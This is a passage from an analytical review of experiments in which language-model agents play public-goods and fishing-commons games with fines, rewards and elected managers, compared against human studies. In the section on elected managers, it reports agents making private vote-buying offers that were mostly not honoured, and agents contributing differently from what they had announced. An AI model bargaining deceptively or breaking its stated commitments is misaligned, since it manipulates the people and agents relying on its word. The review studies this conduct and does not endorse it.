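| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 9.8 | 9.5 | −0.3 |
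| 1.5B | 13.0 | 10.8 | −2.2 |
| 3B | 11.4 | 9.1 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 15.6 | 13.6 | −2.0 |
| 14B | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.5 |

Contributions were lower with fines at every size. Teo gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance, but the table shows no increase like the one seen in humans.

Part of the contrast comes from the games without fines. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give less and less, so by the tenth round fines can prevent a large drop in giving. The Qwen agents' contributions stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, and without fines the 7B agents ended up giving about as much as people give when they can be fined. This does not explain the result for the 32B model, which gave only 8 tokens and could have given much more.

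The prompts may be a bigger problem. None of the requests for a contribution reproduced in Teo's appendix mentions fines. The agent reads what it and the others gave in earlier rounds and what it earned, but not that the others can fine it or have done so. If agents in the games with fines received the same requests, the threat of a fine could not have affected how much they gave, and a past fine could have done so only by lowering the earnings figure. Fehr and Gächter's students, by contrast, knew about the fining stage before they decided how much to give.

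Teo also tested whether the name of the fine matters. The price and the effect stayed the same, but the prompt called the fine a punishment, a deduction, a fee or simply points. The figures above come from the "deduction" version. Last-round contributions under the four names were as follows:

| | Punishment | Deduction | Fee | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.1 | 10.8 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 7B | 12.6 | 13.6 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
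| 14B | 10.7 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| 32B | 8.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.9 |

The name given to the fines affected contributions, but harsher names did not consistently lower them. "Punishment" produced the highest contributions of the four names in three of the models and the lowest in the 7B model. The cost was identical in all four versions, yet the 14B model's contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens, a spread more than twice the largest drop in the main comparison. With the word "fee", the 7B agents gave slightly more than they did without fines. These differences count against Teo's conclusion that fines reduce contributions through their economic cost and not through the associations of the word.

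Bin Tareaf found larger drops. In four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, last-round contributions were significantly lower with fines, by as much as 53 percent of the 20-token endowment. Again, contributions had little room to rise. Without fines, eight of the eleven models with complete results already gave more than three quarters of their tokens in the last round, and two of those eight gave everything. Fines could therefore lower these models' contributions much more than raise them. Qwen3-32B gave nothing in the last round without fines, so its contributions could not fall.

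A fairer test of whether fines can sustain cooperation would use agents that, like people, contribute less over time without fines. Qwen3-32B was the only one of the eleven models whose contributions declined over the ten rounds. Bin Tareaf also ran a simple program that gives roughly what others gave before. Its contributions fell from 48 to 7 percent of the endowment, much as people's do, so the game itself allows the human pattern.

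### Whom the agents fine

Fines can sustain contributions only if they fall mainly on free riders. To see whom the Qwen agents fined, Teo fitted a straight line relating the punishment an agent received to the amount it had contributed. The slope is the change in punishment for each extra token contributed. It is negative when low contributors receive heavier fines, as they did in Zurich, and positive when high contributors do.

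| | Slope, round 1 | Slope, all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 1.41 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 7B | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| 32B | −0.30 | −0.25 |

In the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, agents that gave more received more punishment. The 32B model fined low contributors more heavily, while the 0.5B and 3B models fined high and low contributors almost equally. The pattern shows no steady trend with model size. Teo adds that the slope between contribution and punishment changes considerably with the name of the fine, and treats the finding as secondary until someone replicates it.

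Teo calls the positive slopes antisocial, but the slope doesn't account for the punisher's own contribution, which Herrmann and colleagues compared with the target's. If an agent that gave 20 tokens imposes a larger fine on a member who gave 15 than on one who gave 5, the slope becomes more positive. Yet neither fine is antisocial by Herrmann's definition, because the punisher gave more than both members. Comparing the models with the 16 groups of students would require counting the fines that meet that definition.

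Some antisocial punishment among people is revenge, but revenge cannot explain fines in the first round, when nobody has yet been fined. The slopes for the 1.5B and 14B models were steeper in that round than over the whole game. The 7B model's first-round slope was negative, so its tendency to fine high contributors appeared only in later rounds.

A poor understanding of the task could produce the same slopes. The prompt lists what each member gave, for example 14, 8 and 11, and the model has to write a number from 0 to 10 beside each name. A small model might write larger numbers beside larger numbers. Listing what each member *kept* instead could test this. A model that matches numbers would then fine free riders most, while a model that fines members for contributing more would still fine high contributors.

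The newer models in Liu, Shang and colleagues' experiment didn't reliably target free riders either. They fined each other 6.7 times per game on average, or roughly 6 percent of the 120 opportunities in a full game, where each of four agents can fine three others in each of ten rounds. About 52 percent of the fines fell on agents that had given at least their group's average. Choosing targets at random would give a similar figure, because around half of a group is usually at or above its average. This suggests that the fines were poorly aimed more than that the agents were hostile towards contributors.

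Madmoun and Lahlou published some of the reasoning that agents wrote before deciding. A DeepSeek-V3 agent fined a player who had given 10 tokens when others had given 12 to 15, citing a lesson about immediate punishment from an earlier game. A Mixtral agent held back because fines might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". Madmoun and Lahlou selected these examples, and they do not report how often agents fined each other or how the fines related to contributions. Still, the examples show that models sometimes produce the standard arguments for and against punishment from research on people. The lessons may have encouraged this. Another model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote them, and its instructions included a sample lesson that advised punishing only the lowest contributor.

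### What happens after a fine

Teo also tested for retaliation by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation is close to zero at every size, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12. Teo takes this as evidence that the models do not retaliate.

The prompts make that conclusion hard to support. The prompt that asks an agent to assign fines lists the current round's contributions but nothing about earlier rounds. An agent that doesn't know it has been fined cannot retaliate, so even a model strongly disposed to retaliate would show a correlation near zero. The students in Herrmann's experiment at least knew that someone had fined them, and a proper test would need to give models at least that much information.

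In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, the prompt included all past contributions and punishments, so retaliation was possible, but they did not measure it. One published example suggests a different reaction. In the tenth round, a Qwen2.5-72B agent noted that it had been "heavily punished" despite giving about as much as the others. It decided to contribute nothing because no rounds remained in which cooperation or punishment could matter. Fining an average contributor gives it no reason to contribute more, since giving the average amount did not protect it from fines.

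Liu, Shang and colleagues found that agents that had just been fined gave no more in the next round than agents that had not. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiment, by contrast, most partners raised their contributions after a fine, but this result compares each player with their own previous contribution rather than with unfined players. A free rider who moves from 2 tokens to 8 after a fine has reacted strongly but still gives less than an unfined member who always gives 10. Comparing each agent with its own previous contribution would separate the effect of the fine from the kind of agent that tends to receive it.

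Other evidence also suggests that models and people react differently to what others in their group do. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the earnings of human groups in 250 public-goods games, some with punishment and some without. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is about as close as a second sample of people would come. A language model with no description of the players scored −1.0. When the prompt stated how sharply each simulated player cuts contributions after others behave badly, the score rose to 65.5. That score pools all the games, so it does not isolate the effect of fines, but it suggests that the model's default reaction to bad conduct caused much of the error.

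### Whether more punishment causes larger declines

In Bin Tareaf's experiment, the median model bought punishment in 97 percent of its ten-round games. A game counts even if only one of its 120 opportunities led to a fine, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents punished. The amount spent is more informative, with a median of 2.5 tokens per agent per round. Spending at that level removes another 7.5 tokens from the average agent, for a total loss of 10. Full cooperation raises earnings by 12 tokens a round, so fines on this scale would use up most of the possible gain.

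Bin Tareaf found that models that spent more on fines tended to show larger drops in contributions when fines were available. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the models, was −0.84 across 11 models. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, never fined anyone, and their contributions did not change. Bin Tareaf infers that agents in these groups respond to punishment in the opposite way from people.

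A correlation between models cannot establish that fining lowers contributions. The eleven models differ in size, training and developer, any of which could influence both fining and contributing. For example, a model that follows instructions poorly might fine carelessly and also lose track of the game when the second stage lengthens the prompt. Causation could also run the other way, since agents may fine more once contributions have started to fall. Seven of the eleven models belong to the Qwen family, so the sample provides less information than eleven unrelated models would.

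Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished. Without fines, every Qwen3-8B agent gave all 20 tokens in both the first and last rounds, and every Qwen3-14B agent gave exactly half. When all agents give the same amount, there is no free rider to fine. Such rigid behaviour could explain both the absence of fines and the unchanged contributions, without either causing the other. These two models are at one end of the ranking and probably strengthen the correlation.

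To establish a cause, an experimenter would have to change the amount of punishment while keeping the model the same, for instance by capping what agents can spend or by having the program impose fines at random. Liu, Shang and colleagues came closest to this. They ran 268 matched sets of games, with 67 sets for each of their four models. Every set contained one ordinary game and five others that differed only in a sentence added to all the agents' descriptions:

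| Example of the added sentence | Change in fines per game (from 6.7) | Change in how often agents gave anything (from 84.8%) | Change in average contribution (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are willing to spend to make a point, even when it costs you." | +15.6 | −2.7 points | +1.45 |
| "You do not like ending a period with less than the others got." | +4.6 | +0.4 points | +1.26 |
| "You put in about what you expect the others to put in." | −3.6 | +12.0 points | +0.98 |
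| "You will not meet these people again." | +0.8 | −11.5 points | −0.93 |
| "You take the option that leaves you the most credits." | −4.9 | −78.6 points | −7.61 |

The sentence about making a point more than tripled the number of fines. Agents then contributed slightly less often, but their average contribution rose. This suggests that more frequent fines don't always make contributions collapse. Agents still fined each other fairly rarely, about one fine per agent every two rounds, so heavier punishment might have a different effect.

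The added sentence could also have changed contributions directly. An agent that is "willing to spend to make a point" might give more to set an example, whether or not anyone fines it. The other rows show no consistent relationship between fines and contributions. Fines halved and contributions rose when agents were told to match what they expected from others, but both nearly disappeared when agents were told to take the most profitable option.

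That last result affects how the studies compare, because Madmoun and Lahlou told every agent that its sole objective was to maximise its personal score. When Liu, Shang and colleagues tried a similar instruction while setting up their game, contributions stayed near zero, so they replaced it with a neutral request to decide how to use the credits. They also kept only the four of seven candidate models whose contributions could both rise and fall. The 84.8 percent figure therefore comes from models chosen partly because they neither always contributed nor always refused.

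### When fines cost more than cooperation earns

Madmoun and Lahlou were mainly interested in communication and practice in simpler games as ways of improving cooperation. They report earnings but not spending on fines, which can be estimated with the formula at the start of this section. Over ten rounds, a player earns 200 tokens if nobody contributes or fines, and 320 if everyone contributes everything and nobody fines.

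In one comparison, they let agents send each other non-binding messages before contributing. The share of tokens contributed rose from 48 to 71 percent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. If these shares are averages over the whole game, fines must account for the gap between what the contributions should have produced and what the agents received:

| | Earnings that contributions alone would give | Actual earnings | Implied spending on fines, per agent per round |
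|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | 257.6 | 184.4 | 1.8 |
| With messages | 285.2 | 127.5 | 3.9 |

Messages therefore seem to have roughly doubled spending on fines while contributions went up, whereas among Bin Tareaf's models heavier spending accompanied larger declines. Despite the higher contributions, the group ended up poorer than if its members had ignored each other. Madmoun and Lahlou's explanation is that agents who announced cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. Alternatively, a message may turn a low contribution into a broken promise, giving the other agents more reason to fine the contributor. Checking either explanation would require a record of who fined whom.

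They also ran the game with a multiplier of 4.0 instead of 1.6. With messages, contributions reached 100 percent. But in a group of four, this multiplier returns one token to the contributor for each token given, so players gain nothing by free riding. The reported earnings of 480 tokens are hard to explain. Without fines, ten rounds of full contribution would pay 800 tokens, while six rounds would pay exactly 480. Their only runs with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview used this version and gave the same 480 tokens with messages, so they provide little evidence of how these models use fines when cooperation is costly.

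In the practice experiment, some agents played a series of simpler games first. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short strategic lesson that the agents read before the next. Agents that went straight to the game with fines earned 211.7 tokens on average, while those that had completed the full series earned 153.6. Contributions can only raise a group's average above 200, so fines must have destroyed at least 46 tokens per agent after the full series.

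The early games lasted only three rounds, and the lessons often concluded that defecting from the start was best. When Madmoun and Lahlou replaced the lessons with neutral advice, such as considering options carefully, earnings rose to 251.1 tokens. Changing a few sentences in the prompt thus moved average earnings by almost 100 tokens, and a much smaller difference between models would usually look important. However, agents with no practice earned 211.7 tokens in this experiment but only 184.4 in the communication experiment, although the game is supposedly the same. Some unreported difference between the two sets of runs may account for part of the smaller effects.

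### How independent the findings are

Teo and Bin Tareaf both find that the option to fine does not raise contributions the way it does among humans, but their studies are less independent than two experiments on unrelated groups of people would be. All six of Teo's models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, and seven of Bin Tareaf's eleven models with usable results are Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B appear in both studies. Models from one developer are likely to share training data and methods, so a tendency from training could affect both sets of results.

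The two models used in both studies also behaved differently in each. Without fines, Qwen2.5-7B gave about 9.6 tokens in Bin Tareaf's last round and 15.6 in Teo's, while Qwen2.5-14B gave 15.8 tokens in Bin Tareaf's game and 12.5 in Teo's. The rules were the same, but the prompts and some settings differed. These gaps of 3 to 6 tokens are larger than any change that Teo attributes to fines in the main comparison. Bin Tareaf's own tests confirm that rewording the prompts can change behaviour a good deal.

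In Liu, Shang and colleagues' games with newer models, none of them from the Qwen family, the share of agents giving anything still fell, from 88.6 percent in the first three rounds to 79.2 percent in the last three. There was no version without fines, so it is impossible to tell whether contributions would otherwise have fallen further. But the decline does show that being able to fine each other was not enough to keep these agents contributing as steadily as the partners in Zurich.

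These four experiments also don't include the strongest models of 2026, which may not behave like small Qwen models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares 25 models and reports cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates also changed between generations from the same developer. OpenAI's fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash.

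Teo's agents mostly kept contributing even when the prompt told them that the round was the last. In Affonso's ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. These rates concern cooperation, not fines, but they affect how one should measure the effect of fines. Teo and Bin Tareaf both judged fines by last-round contributions, which could miss nine rounds of cooperation by a model like Gemini 3 Pro. A study of newer models would therefore need to report every round.

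## Groups that choose or elect who may punish

In the repeated games described so far, the experimenter let every player fine every other. Outside the laboratory, people often choose whether to join a group that enforces its rules, and many groups let only one person punish. Two experiments with language models let agents make similar choices. In the first, each agent decides every round whether to join a sanctioning institution, a group whose rules let members reward or punish one another. In the second, agents elect a manager who alone can reward and punish.

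### How people came to choose sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach published the human version of the first experiment in 2006. Their 84 participants played in seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose between a sanctioning institution and one without sanctions, then played a public-goods game with whoever had made the same choice. Each person received 20 tokens for this first stage and another 20 for a second stage, in which members of the sanctioning institution could spend them on one another. A player's earnings were

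first stage: 20 − *c* + 1.6*C*/*n*

second stage: 20 − *s* + *r* − 3*p*

Here *c* is the player's contribution, *C* is the total contributed in the institution, and *n* is the number of members. The player spends *s* tokens on sanctions and receives *r* reward tokens and *p* punishment tokens. People in the other institution kept their second 20 tokens. Everyone therefore earned 40 tokens in a round if nobody contributed, and 52 if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions.

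Gürerk (2007) reports in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* that only 36.9 percent of people joined the sanctioning institution in the first round. They contributed 12.7 tokens on average, against 7.3 in the sanction-free one, but earned less (38.1 tokens against 44.4) because they punished so heavily. From the fifth round on, high contributors in the sanctioning institution earned more than free riders outside it, and people switched to it. By the last round, 92.9 percent had joined and were contributing 19.4 tokens on average, while the few who stayed outside contributed nothing.

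About 80 percent of people raised their contribution when they moved to the sanctioning institution, and 63 percent began to punish others as soon as they arrived. A player who cared only about her own earnings would have contributed to avoid punishment, but would have let others pay to punish.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria set in advance. In Oxford, only 63.9 percent of people chose the sanctioning institution in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than outsiders. The early reluctance to join did not reappear, as between 53 and 69 percent joined in the first round. Final contributions in the sanctioning institution averaged 19.8 tokens in Zurich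 but only 10.7 in Valencia, so the human benchmark for this game depends on where the experimenters recruit.

### Seven agents and two institutions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues kept the separate 20 tokens for sanctions and the multiplier of 1.6, but had seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. Between January and March 2025 they tested four models that answer directly and three reasoning models from OpenAI, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. They sorted the results into four patterns:

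| Pattern | Models | Runs of each | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly cooperative | DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | Nearly all joined the sanctioning institution, and contributions rose |
| Increasingly defecting | o1-mini | 5 | Agents left it, and contributions fell to zero |
| No change | o3-mini at low and medium effort | 5 | Contributions stayed fixed, for example at 10 tokens |
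| Unstable | o1-preview, o3-mini at high effort | 1 | Agents switched between contributing and free riding |

Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini agents behaved very differently. Llama agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, chose the sanctioning institution 99.6 percent of the time and never contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The o1-mini agents contributed 5.4 tokens on average, chose the institution 28 percent of the time and contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69 percent of cases. One o3-mini agent at medium effort said it first contributed 10 tokens to balance its own benefit with the group's, and later did so to follow the group's norm. It and the agents around it contributed 10 tokens in all 15 rounds. At that level each agent earns 46 tokens a round, 6 fewer than each could have earned.

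The evidence for the four patterns is uneven. Only one model increasingly defected, and the unstable pattern comes from only two games, because a single run of o1-preview cost about 55 dollars. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but all the reasoning models they tested were made by OpenAI, so the result may reflect how one company trained its models in 2024 and early 2025. The result fits the one-shot games of Li and Shirado, where OpenAI's o1 gave and punished less than GPT-4o.

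The written explanations of one o1-mini agent suggest how punishment can fail when players are free to leave. The agent joined the sanctioning institution in the first round, hoping to encourage higher contributions, and contributed 10 tokens. It later reported earning about −10.7 tokens in that round and blamed the punishment it had received. The 10 tokens it kept, its share of the pot and the 20 tokens for sanctions would have given it at least 32 before any sanctions. Even if it had spent all 20 sanctioning tokens on other agents, they must have assigned it at least eight punishment tokens. In the next round it moved to the institution without sanctions and contributed nothing, and it was still free riding in round 10.

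People tended to contribute about 0.44 tokens more in the next round for each punishment token they received. But Gürerk calculated this figure only for people who stayed in the sanctioning institution, so it leaves out anyone who responded to punishment by leaving, as the o1-mini agent did.

The rules also differed slightly for a participant alone in an institution. A person in that position earned a flat 40 tokens, according to Lo Iacono and colleagues, but the formula in the agents' prompts multiplies a lone agent's contribution by 1.6 and returns all of it, so an agent that contributes everything earns 52. One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14 and gave it as a reason to contribute. A full contribution from an agent that expects to be alone is therefore not evidence of cooperation.

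### Rewards instead of punishments

The agents differed most from people in how they used sanctions. People assigned 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. The models assigned between 0.00 and 0.88, and the four that answer directly assigned between 0.00 and 0.50. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this a different way of enforcing norms and doubt that the models understand deterrence.

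The payoffs give agents a reason to prefer rewards to punishments. A reward costs the giver one token and gives the receiver one, so the group's total stays the same. A punishment costs the punisher one token and the target three, so the group loses four. If each of seven agents gives one token to each of the others, they all end up with what they started with. An agent that wants a high group total, or expects others to return a favour, therefore has reason to reward even if it fully understands deterrence.

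People faced the same prices and still punished more, so prices can't explain the whole difference. The agents also had less to punish. In the first round of the human experiment, 16 percent of those in the sanctioning institution gave 5 tokens or fewer, whereas the Llama agents never gave so little. When every member contributes 20 tokens, there is no free rider to fine, so an agent that wants to use its sanctioning tokens is left with rewards. One Llama agent proposed rewarding everyone equally for their consistent contributions, and added that it might punish agents who had not contributed fully, "if there were any". To test this directly, researchers could place a programmed free rider in a group of Llama agents and record how the agents respond.

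The ratio also doesn't show how often agents punish. An agent that punishes once and rewards twice has the same ratio as one that punishes 100 times and rewards 200 times. Neither the results table nor the appendices of the 2025 paper give the number of punishments or rewards, the share of opportunities agents used or the number of tokens they spent. The examples suggest that the use of sanctions varied widely. The o3-mini agent that always contributed 10 tokens reported using no sanctions, while the o1-mini agent faced heavy fines in its first round, although both models' ratios are below 1.

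GPT-4o sorted the arguments that agents gave for their decisions into categories, and the appendices report the counts. In the increasingly cooperative models, 31 percent of explanations for sanctioning decisions mentioned avoiding retaliation and 35 percent mentioned moral considerations, compared with only 1 percent of explanations for contributions that mentioned moral considerations. Agents might therefore have held back some punishment to avoid retaliation, but these percentages cover decisions to reward, to punish and to do nothing, so they don't measure how often this happened.

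The human ratio comes from seven groups and has a standard error of 0.60, which implies a 95 percent confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 3.1. A repeat of the experiment could therefore plausibly find people rewarding more than they punish. Other human figures in the results table are not directly comparable with the models' figures, which cover all agents and all rounds. The human average of 18.3 tokens covers only members of the sanctioning institution, and the 92.9 percent of people choosing that institution is a figure for the last round only.

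### People often start with rewards too

Gürerk's later experiments separated rewards from punishments. In one, some people chose between an institution without sanctions and one that allowed only punishment, and 31 percent chose punishment in the first round. Others chose between an institution without sanctions and one that allowed only rewards, and 76 percent chose rewards in the first round. By the last round, members of the punishment institution contributed all their tokens on average, while members of the reward institution contributed 7 of 20. Rewards failed to sustain contributions even though each token spent on a reward gave the receiver three.

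In another experiment, a randomly chosen leader in each of ten teams chose between the power to reward and the power to punish for the next ten rounds. Nine of the ten leaders chose rewards at first, but by the final ten rounds six had chosen punishment. Three of the four who switched from rewards after the first ten rounds had been contributing far more than their teammates, so they probably switched partly out of disappointment with the others.

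People who have not yet seen rewards fail therefore often prefer them. Agents in the increasingly cooperative groups never saw rewards fail, because contributions rose anyway. Their low ratios might reflect that experience more than a lasting aversion to punishment. The o1-mini agents did see contributions collapse, but most responded by leaving the institution that allowed them to punish.

### How the result held up in other versions

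Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the particular rules. They changed the multiplier, the cost and strength of punishment, and the endowment, and ran each version once with Llama-3.3-70B and once with o1-mini. They also rewrote the prompt as a story about a community project. The table gives average contributions as a percentage of the endowment, followed by the share of choices in favour of the sanctioning institution.

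| Version | Llama: contribution | Llama: chose sanctions | o1-mini: contribution | o1-mini: chose sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 99.6% | 26.9% | 28.0% |
| Multiplier 1.2 | 93.7% | 99.0% | 19.8% | 26.7% |
| Multiplier 2.5 | 94.0% | 100% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Punishment costs 1, removes 1 | 94.0% | 100% | 30.7% | 35.2% |
| Punishment costs 3, removes 3 | 92.3% | 100% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
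| Endowment of 10 | 94.7% | 100% | 49.6% | 50.5% |
| Endowment of 40 | 85.8% | 100% | 15.1% | 19.0% |

The gap between Llama and o1-mini remained after every change, which is good evidence that it does not depend on one set of numbers. With the story prompt, Llama agents again gave 94 percent of their tokens, while the share of o1-mini contributions of 5 tokens or fewer fell from 69 to 46 percent.

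The checks don't address the preference for rewards, because none of them changed the price or value of a reward and the reported results omit the ratio of punishments to rewards. Llama's contributions barely changed when punishment became three times as expensive or its effect was cut by two thirds, as one would expect if Llama agents hardly used punishment and did not need the threat of it.

### Managers with the power to punish

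Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave the power to punish to one agent at a time. Five agents play a public-goods game for 20 rounds, again with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. One agent, the manager, contributes like the rest but also sees what each agent gave, while the four workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment removes three tokens from its target, and each token spent on rewards adds three.

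A single manager cannot leave the punishing to someone else, which removes the second-order dilemma of ordinary groups. Even a selfish manager has a reason to punish. A worker who withholds all 20 tokens gains 13.6, and a fine of 15, which costs the manager 5, cancels that gain. If the worker then contributes fully, the manager's share of the pot rises by 6.4 tokens a round. But the budget covers only two such fines, so the manager could not cancel the gains of three free riders in the same round.

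Rewards are more attractive here than in the game with two institutions because each token spent on a reward adds two to the group's total. The payoff formula deducts all spending from the manager's own earnings. The published instructions to managers describe the two budgets and their effect on others but do not mention this deduction, so some managers may have treated sanctions as free.

Seyedin and colleagues ran the game in June 2026 with GPT-4o (by then two years old), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. They count an agent as cooperating if it contributes anything, so a group can reach 100 percent cooperation while giving half its tokens or less, as Claude agents did by contributing 10 tokens each.

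Their most striking claim is that Grok cooperated 16 percent of the time on its own and 100 percent of the time once a manager could punish it. The groups with managers could also exchange messages, however, and the groups without managers in this comparison could not. Other runs show what happened without any manager. The table gives the percentage of contributions above zero in groups of one model:

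| | No messages, first set of runs | No messages, second set | Public and private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Gemini | 96 | 55.5 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 64 | 97 | 100 |
| Grok | 16 | 4.5 | 95 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0 | 62 |

Messages alone raised Grok's cooperation to 95 percent, so the manager can account for at most 5 points. Qwen reached 62 percent with messages alone and between 56 and 76 percent with messages and a manager. The first two columns describe the same conditions, yet Gemini's results differ by about 40 points and DeepSeek's by 33, so differences of 5 or 10 points between other conditions could easily be noise.

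Groups that mixed five of the six models provide a better test, because their agents could send messages both with and without a manager. With an elected manager, all six combinations cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Without one, the group that excluded Qwen cooperated 99.5 percent of the time, while the five that included it fell to between 80.5 and 90 percent. Seyedin and colleagues ran each combination without a manager only twice, but the drop in all five groups with Qwen suggests that a manager helps when a group contains an agent inclined to free ride.

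### Did the managers punish?

A manager can have an effect without fining anyone. Seyedin and colleagues placed a permanent manager from one model over four workers from another in six pairings. Cooperation ranged from 91 to 100 percent, and the results table lists no punishments or rewards in any pairing. If the table is right, the threat of fines or the exchange of messages must have been enough to sustain cooperation.

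However, the zeros are hard to reconcile with other figures in the same table. A group of five agents that contributes everything for 20 rounds ends with 1,200 more tokens than if it had kept everything, but the table lists a gain of 1,520 for the group in which Claude managed Grok. Rewards could supply the extra tokens, so either the table fails to count them or the researchers calculated the gains another way.

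Seyedin and colleagues describe Grok as a manager who enforces only through punishment and GPT-4o as one who rarely uses its powers, but they publish no punishment rates to support these descriptions. They list punishment-only and reward-only managers as possible conditions of the game, but none of the twelve experiments compares the two, so the study cannot show whether cooperation depends on punishment, on rewards or on having someone in charge.

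Seyedin and colleagues varied who could see a manager's punishments. In the transparent version, everyone learned whom the manager had punished, by how much and why. In the hidden version, only the target knew, and in the anonymous version, the target saw a loss without an explanation. The researchers measured how often agents contributed much less or more than they had announced. Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never did this under transparent punishment, but did in 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of messages, respectively, under anonymous punishment. Qwen's rate was about 21 percent in both the transparent and anonymous versions. The researchers advise caution about differences of a few percentage points and give no measure of variation between runs. They also do not report whether managers punished more, or more fairly, when others could see the punishments.

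### Voting for the manager

In most of the experiments, agents vote for a manager every five rounds. The current manager defends its record, and all candidates make speeches and may send private offers to individual voters. Each agent has one vote and may vote for itself. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random.

Voters almost never replaced a manager. In groups of one model, the sitting manager won all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Claude and Grok. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the low turnover to opponents splitting their votes among several candidates, and conclude that elections do not correct bad leadership. But the mixed groups were already cooperating almost all the time, so their voters had little reason to want a new manager. An experimenter could test whether agents would remove a bad manager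 by installing one that fines high contributors and then holding an election.

Paying the manager made more agents bargain for the position. Without a salary, only Claude and Qwen offered private deals, at rates of 20 and 12 per 100 agent-rounds (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Claude's rate rose to 23.8 and Qwen's to 26, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok also made offers. GPT-4o made none in either case. The two sides honored only 18 percent of the deals that the researchers could trace from the vote to the promised reward.

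Claude was the only model to bring up punishment in private messages. It did so 13 times across all the experiments, always while campaigning to become manager. In one, it told a strong contributor that it was running to "ensure free-riders face consequences".

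## Commons and populations that change over generations

Researchers have built other games with two features that the language-model games described so far lack: a shared stock that agents can use up, and newcomers who copy a population's most successful members. Punishment in these games can help preserve the stock or influence which strategies survive.

### A lake with rules written in words

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, placed ten agents beside a lake that can hold 300 fish. In each round an agent chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, and catches

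*h* = *αeR*

fish, where *R* is the number of fish in the lake and *α* is the efficiency of fishing. If *S* fish remain after everyone has fished, the next round begins with

*S* + *rS*(1 − *S*/300).

The stock grows slowly when few fish are left to breed or when the lake is almost full, and fastest when 150 remain. With the growth rate *r* at 0.6 (the "rich" lake), at most 45 fish can grow back in a round, or 4.5 per agent. At 0.2 (the "harsh" lake), at most 15 can, or 1.5 per agent. Each agent eats a fixed amount every round and starves if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

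The agents never see these formulas. They have to work out the effects of fishing from their own results and from other villagers' effort and savings. The researchers gave each agent a starting attitude, either altruistic ("Preserve the lake for future generations") or selfish ("Take as much as you can before others do").

At the end of each round, every agent proposes a community policy in a sentence or two, the agents vote, and the program announces the winning text word for word. In one DeepSeek-R1 group, the first policy was for everyone to fish with full effort, but by round 10 it had become a limit of 0.6.

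The agents themselves, not a program, judge whether anyone has broken the policy. Each agent reads it, looks at what the others did, and replies with the number of one villager to punish, or with "N/A". An effort limit of 0.6 is easy to apply because the agents can see each other's effort. But under one GPT-4o policy, villagers with high payoffs were encouraged to "maintain or slightly reduce" their effort, so each agent had to decide for itself what counted as a violation. Agents are also prompted to consider their personal beliefs, so a greedy agent and a cautious one may punish different villagers under the same policy.

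An agent that punishes loses *γ* from its savings, and its target loses *β*. Gupta and colleagues describe *γ* as positive in their methods, but their list of parameters sets it at 0, with *β* at 10. If the language models played with those values, punishers lost nothing, so this was not costly punishment. A penalty of 10 would also be severe. An agent's share of the largest sustainable catch would take more than two rounds to make up that loss in the rich lake, and almost seven in the harsh one. Since a run ends when the first agent starves, a single punishment could end it.

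### Which models kept the lake alive

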